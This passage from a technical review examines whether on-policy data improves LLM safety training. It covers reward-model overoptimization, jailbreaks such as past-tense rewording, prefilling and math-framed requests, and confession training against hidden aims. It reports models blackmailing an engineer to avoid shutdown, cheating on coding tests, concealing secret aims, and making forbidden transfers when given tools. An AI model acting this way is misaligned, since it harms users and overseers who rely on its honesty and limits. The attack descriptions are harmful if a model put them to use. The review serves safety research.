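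Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, separated two features that RLHF combines. One is sampling from the current model, and the other is actively lowering the probability of bad responses. DPO has only the latter, and SFT on preferred responses has neither. The researchers used toy problems, synthetic language tasks and two chat datasets. Both features helped, and they worked better together, especially when the best responses were ones the starting model rarely gave. When it already gave them often, SFT could be enough. (In the experiments on forgetting, by contrast, penalizing wrong answers made little difference.)

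If this carries over to safety, a model that already refuses most harmful requests may need neither feature, while one that nearly always complies would benefit from both. The second model would also be harder to train online, because it would rarely write a refusal for the reward model to score.

### When judging is easier than writing

These results were puzzling because fresh responses contain no new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that online and offline preference training have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the best fit for each. In practice, the reward model and the policy usually have nearly the same architecture.

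They still found a gap between online and offline training in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for both methods. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. Online training outperformed offline training by about 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results, so having more examples doesn't seem to explain the gap.

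Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. If networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model can learn to judge summaries well from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to write them well. Online training then only has to find a policy that scores well under the reward model's simple rule, while offline training has to teach the policy to write summaries directly from the comparisons.

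This explanation implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests supported this. When the summaries were only two words long, online training added at most about one percentage point. It also added nothing when summaries were scored by their overlap with a particular human-written summary. To judge by that standard, a reward model has to have learned the human summary, and a model that has learned it can write it out. Another round of offline training still improved the score slightly, so there was room for improvement. In ordinary summarization, a reward model much smaller than the policy identified good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which also suggests that judging is simple there.

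The argument applies to safety only to the extent that judging a response is easier than writing one, and for plain refusals the difference may be small. It is easy to recognize that instructions for making a poison are harmful, but it is also easy to write "I can't help with that." Simple refusals may therefore be like the two-word summaries, with little to gain from online training. Tang and colleagues found a smaller gap on harmlessness, which is consistent with this, although the gap was also small on general chat.

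Online training can help more when a safe response is hard to write but easy to check. For example, an answer about a drug overdose might have to give emergency advice without explaining how to make the overdose more dangerous. A reader could spot a dangerous detail much more easily than write the whole answer. The same may be true of long tasks with tools, where Swamy and colleagues expect online training in general to have a larger advantage.

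Borderline requests are different because they are hard to judge as well as to answer. A question about mixing household chemicals could come from a worried parent or from someone planning harm, and the right answer might depend on a long policy with many exceptions. A reward model would have to learn those exceptions, which could be as difficult as learning to answer well. Honesty raises a similar problem, because judging whether "I'm not sure" is honest requires information about whether the language model could have answered correctly.

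### When the model's own pairs work worse

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) found that the better source of preference pairs depends on the model. The researchers used DPO to train models either on the responses supplied with the UltraFeedback dataset or on the model's own responses, refreshed between two rounds. The prompts were the same, and the same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives the percentage-point change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

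| Model at the start of the round | Dataset's responses | Model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on the dataset's responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on its own responses | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3's own responses were about three times as effective as the dataset's, while Zephyr's own were about 0.4 times as effective. Zephyr reached its highest win rate, 33.3%, by training on the dataset's responses first and its own second, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own responses.

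Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, the model rarely writes good responses, so comparing two of its own teaches it little about what people prefer, and it needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, it often writes good responses, so it gains more from comparing high-quality ones, and its own are a good source.

To check whether variety and quality matter regardless of which model wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. In the first round, these added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own responses and much less than the dataset's. In the second round, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the dataset's responses and 12.5 for Zephyr's own. Quality therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the advantage Zephyr's own responses had in the second round.

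The paper also gives a rule for choosing between the sources. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the model's own responses with two from the dataset. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, developers should train on them. They won 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr at the start and 23% for Phi-2, which matches the results in the table. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its own responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but the dataset's responses still improved the model more.

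The order that worked for Zephyr can also lower a model's score. When Llama-3 trained with a different loss function, first on the dataset's responses and then on its own, its score fell to 12.7%, about half of where it started.

Sun and colleagues measured chat quality rather than safety, but a similar problem can arise with refusals. If a model refuses a harmful request half the time, 50% of sampled response pairs will contain one refusal and one harmful answer. If it refuses 1% of the time, only 2% of pairs will, and nearly all the others will contain two harmful answers. Even a set of 25 responses, the number Swamy and colleagues drew, would include a refusal only 22% of the time. Such a model probably needs refusals from another source, or an instruction to refuse, before it can learn much from comparing its own responses.

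### Rewards compared with self-written refusals

ThinkSafe addresses this shortage by telling the model to refuse while it writes its training data. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. The reward combined a guard model's safety score with a format check, and the model received no refusal instruction during GRPO. As before, a lower combined rate is better.

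| Training | Combined rate | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |

ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time, including the time to generate its data. GRPO preserved reasoning slightly better, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. A shortage of refusals among GRPO's sampled responses could explain much of the difference in safety. If a model refuses a request 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains a refusal about 8% of the time. In the other groups, every response is harmful and the rewards differ little.

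The comparison shows that a good demonstration can be more useful than a fresh response with a score, but it covers only one very small model. A larger model that already refuses more often would produce more refusals for GRPO to reinforce. Instructing the model to refuse during early sampling would make the comparison fairer to GRPO, but those responses would no longer be strictly on-policy.

In *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025), reinforcement learning did better than SFT on another model's responses. Both methods used STAR-1's prompts. SFT trained on STAR-1's responses, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, while reinforcement learning trained on the model's own responses, scored by a general-purpose reward model. AttaQ and AIR-Bench are sets of harmful requests on which higher scores mean safer responses. The last two columns give accuracy on graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

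| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, before training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B, SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| R1-Distill-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

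Reinforcement learning was safer on both benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.07. The benchmark requests weren't in the training data, so this is some evidence that it generalizes better to new harmful requests. The evidence is weak because AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses, and the study didn't test for over-refusal. AttaQ's scores came from another reward model, which could share biases with the one used in training.

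SFT also depended more on how well the data suited the model. STAR-1's responses raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for R1-Distill-7B but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview. R1-Distill-7B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so STAR-1's text resembled its training data. Jia and colleagues found that Granite assigned lower probabilities to the same text. Granite also started from a higher safety score, which left it less room to improve.

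The results from Jia and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues are compatible. Reinforcement learning did better than copying another model's refusals and worse than copying refusals that the model itself wrote under an instruction. Some developers combine demonstrations with rewards. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) begins with a light round of SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, using 1,000 harmful prompts and four responses to each. The responses don't all have to be safe, because they are meant to get the model to start thinking about safety so that reinforcement learning has something useful to reward.

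Neither comparison shows whether SFT or reinforcement learning holds up better against unfamiliar attacks. Jia and colleagues tested no targeted attacks. Lee and colleagues included jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, but their training requests came from the same collection. A proper test would train a model with each method on the same requests, match the two models on over-refusal, and then let an attacker adapt to each model separately.

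### Reward models that go out of date

Online training keeps the responses close to what the language model currently writes, but those responses can become unlike the ones used to train the reward model. Developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons of responses from an early version of the language model, and the language model's responses move further from these as training changes how it writes. Something similar happened in distillation, where the teacher's feedback weakened once the student had begun to comply.

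Tang and colleagues found that as online training went on, their preference model agreed less often with the larger model that stood in for human judges. Win rates rose at first, then fell as the trained model moved further from its starting point. Researchers call this overoptimization, where the score used in training keeps improving while real quality gets worse.

Safety training is vulnerable because refusals have obvious surface features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. That rule might work well on ordinary refusals, since safe responses often begin with "I'm sorry". But a language model trained with this reward model could learn to apologize in response to harmless questions, or to apologize and then give a dangerous answer. It would have learned how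 refusals sound instead of what makes a request harmful, even though it wrote every training response itself.

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which reward models that reason before scoring did better than simpler ones on validation tests. That advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used the reward models to train a language model. The survey also reports that overoptimization occurs with DPO, sometimes before the model has gone through the data once. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but a limited set of pairs can cause similar errors, as the three-response example shows.

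One remedy is to update the reward model as the language model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels, by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current model is likely to write. This made the reward model more accurate on the current model's responses and led to better final results than standard PPO. But reweighting can't help much with responses of a kind missing from the old comparisons, such as an apology followed by harmful instructions.

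New human judgements of the model's current responses can fill such gaps. Xu and colleagues recommend carefully labelling new samples in every round of iterated DPO, although the labels in their own safety experiment came from a learned reward model. Unlike scores from a fixed reward model, new human labels add information about what people want, but they make training slower and more expensive, and they cover only the prompts that developers chose to include.

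## New prompts and attackers: what sampling from the model does not cover

In all of these methods, developers choose the prompts, and the model at most writes the responses. The argument for on-policy data assumes that safety learned from such data carries over to new prompts, attacks and tasks. Sampling from the model gives no direct reason to expect this, because it changes only the responses.

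### Prompts and responses as separate factors

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of training prompts and $\rho(y\mid x)$ the distribution of the responses that receive feedback. After release, prompts come from a different distribution, $q(x)$, and the model writes responses with its policy $\pi$. The KL divergence between use and training then splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\pi\,\|\,p\,\rho)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

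On-policy sampling makes $\rho$ equal to $\pi$, so the last term is zero. The term $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ doesn't involve the responses, so no way of sampling them can reduce it.

The damage from a mismatch in prompts depends on how rare the new prompts were in training. If no prompt is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in training, the rate of harmful responses in use is at most $B$ times the rate on training prompts. Suppose that one training prompt in 1,000 is a harmful request phrased as a question about the past, and that the model answers every such request but makes no other mistakes. Its harmful-response rate on training prompts is just 0.1%, but an attacker who sends only these requests succeeds every time. If the training prompts include none of them, $B$ is infinite and the bound places no useful limit on the rate of harmful responses.

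The theorems about behaviour cloning and DAgger avoid this problem by assuming that the learner starts from the same distribution of situations in training and testing, and that its surroundings respond to its actions in the same way in both. They therefore don't guarantee that a kart that has learned to stay on one track will stay on another.

### A perfect chat model outside chat

Suppose developers have trained a model on its own responses until, in ordinary English chat, it refuses every dangerous request and helps with all the others. After that, the theory's guarantees depend on how a request is made.

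If developers test the model on 3,000 new English requests from the same source as the training prompts and it never fails, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below about 0.1%. The model could still fail every time on a rare kind of request from that source.

If a request is translated into Hindi or rephrased as a question about the past, and training included nothing of that form, the theory doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. The model may well refuse, because it learned in pretraining that both versions mean nearly the same thing, but on-policy sampling doesn't imply that it will.

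The request could also come up at step 40 of a long task, after web pages and program output that look nothing like a chat. The dangerous response might be a tool call instead of text. The theory puts no limit on the chance of a first mistake here. The model also got no practice during chat training at recovering from mistakes in such a task, so errors can build up much as they do after behaviour cloning.

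Finally, someone might supply the first words of the response. The model never wrote those words in training, so even if it always responds safely to the request alone, we can't infer how it will continue from them.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning probably won't stop attacks unlike those in training, because it only makes existing refusals more likely and leaves the ability to produce harmful content intact. This doesn't quite follow, because if training linked refusal to the network's internal representation of harm, refusals would spread to every kind of request that produces that representation.

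Evidence from a multilingual model suggests that networks can represent an unfamiliar request as harmful and still not refuse it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the internal directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones in different languages. The cosine similarity between English and Indic languages was about 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. But the change inside the network that accompanied a refusal was almost unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10, and it was largest in later layers.

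### Rephrased requests

Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording, and 88% when the attacker could try 20 rewordings. Questions about the future worked less well, with success rates falling from 88% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

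These models are long out of date, but most of them had gone through RLHF. Training on their own responses didn't protect them from a simple change to the wording of a sentence.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tested a remedy on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran SFT on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on the other 50 requests, again with 20 rewordings each, and on 100 harmless prompts about similar topics.

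| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Although the model hadn't written the refusals and training involved no fresh sampling, the protection extended to harmful requests outside the training set, because that set covered the way attackers would phrase them. The rise in over-refusal shows that the model also became more suspicious in general, so the 2% mixture is better evidence of a targeted fix than the mixtures that stopped nearly every attack.

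On-policy reinforcement learning can also tie a behavior closely to one form of prompt. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalized it for answering the plain versions. After 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to new requests in the math form had risen from 8% to 82%. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for those framed as stories or hypotheticals. The penalty explains why answers to plain requests stayed safe, but not why the behavior spread more to code than to stories. The effects of safety training could spread just as unevenly across forms of prompt.

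### From chat to tools

Tasks that use tools change far more of the prompt than rewording does. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat in production coding environments and then began to misbehave more widely. RLHF on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the misbehavior persisted on agentic tasks. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) lists more diverse safety training among the remedies that worked in that study.

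*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training against harmful behavior had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training had left a gap, and that the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI acts in such a story.

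They tested this by adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to chat requests from the existing reinforcement-learning environments. The user's messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Mixing in these prompts made the model improve faster on tests that gave it a chance to blackmail, sabotage or frame someone. The model wrote its own responses with or without the additions, so on-policy sampling can't explain the difference. The size of the effect is less clear, since the post's introduction calls it substantial and the results section calls it small but significant.

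Khursheed and colleagues found a gap between chat and agentic tasks in a different model. Before the experiment with math problems, they had trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution. They trained it first on documents about the rules written by another model, then with SFT on its own answers, and finally with on-policy reinforcement learning. The model then gave fewer harmful answers to requests in the math form and cheated less on short written tasks. But it cheated about as often as before on software tasks with impossible tests. In agentic scenarios like Anthropic's, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model.

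A model can also refuse a forbidden action in words but take it when given tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, told two older open models never to transfer more than $1,000 at a time or split a payment to get around the limit. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rule. With a transfer tool, it attempted or completed forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. The two conditions aren't quite equivalent, because a model without tools can only recommend a forbidden transfer.

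Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in six much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Even when told to check that each action was authorized, the models used a forbidden tool and then refused in their final message 219 times. Some of these refusals may be late recoveries, since the model wrote its final message after seeing what the tool returned. But a late recovery may be useless if the tool has already exported private records. The wording of the instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected.

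Training on chats can still carry over to agentic tasks, so training prompts don't strictly need to resemble the tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. In tests where the model itself faced the dilemma and had to act, misbehavior fell from 22% to about 1%. Similar prompts aren't sufficient either, since training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in scenarios very similar to the tests only reduced misbehavior to 15%. The advice explained why some choices were better than others, whereas many of the other examples showed a good action with little discussion of the alternatives.

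Training on prompts that resemble a safety test can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

On-policy safety training can also carry over from one agentic task to another. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for useful work and subtracted a fixed penalty if it broke any stated rule. The training tasks limited resource use, while the test used 32 new tasks in which the required evidence and approvals changed as the work went on. The model finished 89.1% of the new tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 53.1% for a model trained only on the reward for work, though both did all the work. The comparison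 shows the value of safety feedback in agentic tasks, but not of on-policy sampling, since both models learned from their own attempts.

Eshuijs and colleagues show that the setting can strongly affect what a model learns even when the sampling method stays the same. They trained 11 models with on-policy reinforcement learning to satisfy simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement for risky choices. The amount of harmful behavior the models learned fell with model size when they played a therapist (rank correlation −0.84) but rose with size when they played a general assistant giving advice (+0.81). In further experiments, they traced the reversal to features of the prompts, such as the role and how openly the prompts revealed that a user was easy to influence.

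### When an attacker writes the opening

In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's response, and that opening may be one that neither the model nor its teacher would ever write.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why ordinary safety training leaves this weakness. The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a request $x$ is

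$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. As in the forged-prescription example, training can make this product tiny just by making $h_1$ rare, without changing what the model writes after it.

RLHF doesn't teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, because a model that reliably starts with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would do after one. Human-written refusals leave the same gap, since people don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, although it refused nearly every harmful request without those tokens.

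Their remedy was to write the missing examples artificially. They paired 256 harmful requests with harmful answers and refusals. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, it saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained on the refusal from there. The loss was

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big],$$

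where $r$ is the refusal, $k$ is the number of harmful tokens shown, and $y'$ is the original model's own answer to an ordinary request $x'$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

These examples break off in the middle of an instruction and switch to an apology, which a person or model would be unlikely to write. Training on them still reduced attack success, from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied five harmful tokens of the response and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the attacker supplied 40. The model also became more resistant to attacks that don't supply any of the response. Success fell from 65.6% to 19.0% for attacks that add algorithmically optimized text to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks that vary how the model samples its tokens. The model's win rate on a general chat benchmark fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

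Reasoning models have the same weakness, but over longer text, because a user may be able to supply the start of their reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* describes RECAP, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to recover from a flawed start. For half of the safety-related prompts, the model's reasoning begins with about 500 words from another model, which lean towards helping if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The model writes the rest and is rewarded for a good final response. Updates apply only to the tokens it wrote itself, so training is on-policy after the supplied text ends.

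The table compares RECAP with the same reinforcement learning minus the flawed openings, both applied to an 8-billion-parameter model. The first four rows show the percentage of safe responses, and the last row shows a helpfulness score for harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
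| Same requests, flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Requests disguised as code | 22.6 | 57.4 | 81.9 |
| Harmless prompts | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

The two trained models look almost equally safe on plain requests. They differ when someone supplies flawed reasoning, and also on jailbreaks and code, where the model does all its own reasoning. Practice at recovering from flawed reasoning therefore seems to help with unfamiliar prompts too, perhaps because a well-disguised harmful request leads the model into similar reasoning. RECAP models did reconsider their reasoning more often.

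The details of RECAP show how much off-policy text is useful. Safety was lower when every safety prompt came with a flawed opening than when only some did, because the model never practiced starting safely by itself. Safe openings worked worse than none, since the model could earn its reward by continuing them. The source of the flawed openings made little difference. For a Qwen model, openings from a small Llama model worked as well as openings from a relative of Qwen. (In the comparison with Self-ReSET, one of the two models learned much more from its own mistakes, so this may not always hold.)

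### The situations that training should match

Recovery training departs from on-policy sampling but, like DAgger, gives the learner feedback in the states it will meet. In safety, an attacker helps to determine what those states are. Let $s$ be everything the model reads before it writes its first token, including instructions, tool output and any opening that someone else supplied. Developers then want a policy that keeps the following quantity low:

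$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_0,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\text{loss}(s,y)\big]+\lambda\,\max_{a\in A}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim a(\pi),\;y\sim\pi}\big[\text{harm}(s,y)\big].$$

Here $q_0$ is ordinary use, where the loss counts harmful answers, unhelpful answers and needless refusals. $A$ is the set of strategies available to attackers, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to attacks. On-policy sampling provides $y$, but developers still have to supply the right $s$.

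The notation $a(\pi)$ means that an attacker can study the model and choose an attack based on it. As training changes the model, the best attack changes too, so a collection of old attacks goes out of date much as old responses do. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense questions succeeded on 98% of requests to R2D2, a model trained against the attack that adds optimized text to a request. Developers therefore have the same reason to generate new attacks against the current model as to sample new responses from it. Without new attacks, fresh responses protect mainly against what the old prompts cover. That may be why Fu and colleagues' on-policy method did best against supplied openings and worst against an attacker that kept rewriting the prompt.

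Nobody can list every strategy in $A$, so some of a model's safety will always depend on how it generalizes. How it generalizes depends on more than the choice of fine-tuning data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) first trained models on documents about different sets of values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models could generalize to different values. Two models fine-tuned on the same on-policy safety data could likewise differ in how well their safety generalizes.

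To tell such models apart, developers need to keep whole types of situation out of training, such as a language, a family of attacks or all tasks with tools. Holding back only individual requests of a familiar type mostly tests whether the model has learned that type. To test the fourth premise directly, developers could train one model on fresh responses and another on stored ones, using identical prompts and equally detailed feedback, and compare them on types of situation that neither had seen.

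## When data from outside the model teaches more

In a 2026 experiment published on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to confess wrong answers. They trained one version on errors that GPT-4.1 really makes and another on errors that it never makes. The second version was far more honest when tested in situations unlike the training.

### Training a model to confess

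*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced this method, called self-report fine-tuning. In each training conversation, a user asks a factual question and the assistant answers it, correctly in half the conversations and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 of these conversations and tested it on long tasks that came with a secret aim, such as booking flights on one expensive airline. The instructions told the model to keep the aim secret. Before training, it never admitted to having one. After training, its answers separated tasks with a secret aim from tasks without one almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed admissions and false ones.)

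Chaurasia and colleagues changed only the source of the wrong answers, keeping the questions, the wording of the confessions and the training settings the same. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and selected those it got right 40% to 80% of the time. In the own-error version, the wrong answer was one the model had given, while in the outside-error version it was an option the model never chose.

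In the first test, the researchers inserted right or wrong answers to 100 new exam questions into the model's replies, then asked it whether it had been truthful. They measured discrimination, which is the model's confession rate after wrong answers minus its rate after right ones, in percentage points. Without extra instructions, both trained versions and the untrained model did well. When the researchers told the models to defend their answers, only the untrained one failed. When they told the models to argue for their answers and conceal any mistakes, the outside-error version scored 48 and the own-error version scored 5, about the same as the untrained model.

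In the second test, the model acted as a tutor with a secret aim, either to get the user to visit a link or to get the user's email address. The outside-error version scored close to the maximum for admitting the aim when asked directly, and the own-error version scored much lower. Only the outside-error version reliably revealed what the aim was when asked open-ended questions.

This honesty came with lower accuracy. On short factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, versions trained on free-form answers were wrong 48% of the time when the errors in those answers came from outside the model, and 11% when the errors were the model's own. Without this training, GPT-4.1 was wrong 9% of the time when asked again. A model trained with the original method was wrong 43% of the time. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing, because nobody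 would want to release a model that answers this badly.

Developers could keep the trained model as a separate interrogator, but that works less well. When Li and colleagues had it answer questions about tasks the untrained model had carried out, the F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and it became easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues first suspected that GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes, in which case saying "that was wrong" about them wouldn't be a confession from the model's point of view. To test this, they built two more sets of the model's own errors, matched for question difficulty. The model gave the wrong answer 13% of the time on average in one set and 65% in the other. If belief were the problem, the rarer errors should have worked better. But the versions trained on the two sets detected secret aims about equally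 well, and both did far worse than the version trained on errors from outside the model.

This test is weaker than it looks. It used few examples and one evaluation, and an answer the model gives 13% of the time may still be a different kind of answer from one it never gives. The test also can't have used the same questions as the main experiment, because a model that gives one wrong answer 65% of the time is right at most 35% of the time, and the main experiment excluded questions that hard.

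Both versions rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time, which counts against the second suspicion, that the own-error version had learned a narrow habit of rejecting whatever it would have said itself. Such a habit wouldn't extend to unfamiliar answers. The own-error version also rejected more of its own wrong answers, 47% compared with 27% for the outside-error version. Its habit of confessing was therefore broader in this test, but it still didn't carry over.

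Chaurasia and colleagues' remaining hypothesis is that honesty carries over when the model's reports agree with what it believes. The 27% fits this, since a model that thinks its answer is right should say so. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues supports the hypothesis more directly. They used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Training the model to confess according to the truth removed most of the carry-over to secret aims. Much of it returned when they instead trained the model to confess according to its own belief, even though this made the confessions factually false.

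### Which words the model learned to write

Neither version used strictly on-policy data, because the researchers sampled the errors once, before training, and wrote the confessions themselves. So the experiment tests whose mistakes a model should be trained to confess, but not whether it learns more from confessions it wrote itself.

It also matters whether training covered the first answer or only the confession. In the original method, the loss includes every assistant turn, so the model learns to give the wrong answer as well as to admit it. Chaurasia and colleagues don't list their loss settings, but they say the method trains the model to lie in its first answer and doesn't work otherwise. The 48% error rate also suggests that training covered the first answer, because training on confessions alone would be unlikely to make a model forget so many facts.

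If the loss did cover the first answer, the two versions taught different things. Suppose GPT-4.1 answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gives its usual wrong answer 39.9% of the time, and picks some other option 0.1% of the time. Both versions teach it to be right half the time. Giving its usual wrong answer the other half of the time takes only 0.02 nats of reverse KL from the starting model, while giving the option it almost never picks takes 3.0 nats. In the own-error version, the model barely had to change its answers. In the outside-error version, it had to learn to say things it knew were false and then admit it, which is similar to what a model with a secret aim has to do when questioned.

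Li and colleagues found this first step essential. When they trained only on the confessions, the model was much worse at detecting secret aims on two of four tasks and revealed no details on any of the four. Adding an instruction to give a false answer restored some of the effect. They concluded that a model should confess errors it makes "on-policy", by which they mean errors it makes after training has taught it to make them. By that definition, the outside errors in the later experiment become on-policy as training proceeds, so this conclusion does not contradict the later finding.

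Disobedience could also explain part of the result. Li and colleagues found that after training on false answers, the model followed developer instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. In both of the later tests, the instruction to conceal came from the developer, so a less obedient model would confess more without being more honest. Li and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect.

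A clearer experiment would repeat both versions with the loss computed only on the confession. If outside errors still did better, their source would matter in itself. If the two versions did equally well, the benefit would have come from training the model to lie and then admit it. Repeating the work on other models and with more random seeds would also help, since all of these results come from GPT-4.1 and most come from a single seed.

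### Behavior too rare to sample

A model can't learn a behavior from its own samples if none of them contain it. Li and colleagues ran 800 interrogations of GPT-4.1 on tasks that gave it a secret aim, and it never admitted to the aim. A developer who sampled its answers and kept the honest ones would have had no examples to train on.

A simple calculation shows how differently demonstrations and rewards work in this situation. Let $p=\sigma(\theta)$ be the probability that the model confesses, where $\theta$ is a single number that training can adjust. SFT on a written confession pushes $\theta$ up in proportion to

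$$\frac{d\log p}{d\theta}=1-p.$$

Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for each confession pushes it up, on average, in proportion to

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta}=p\,(1-p).$$

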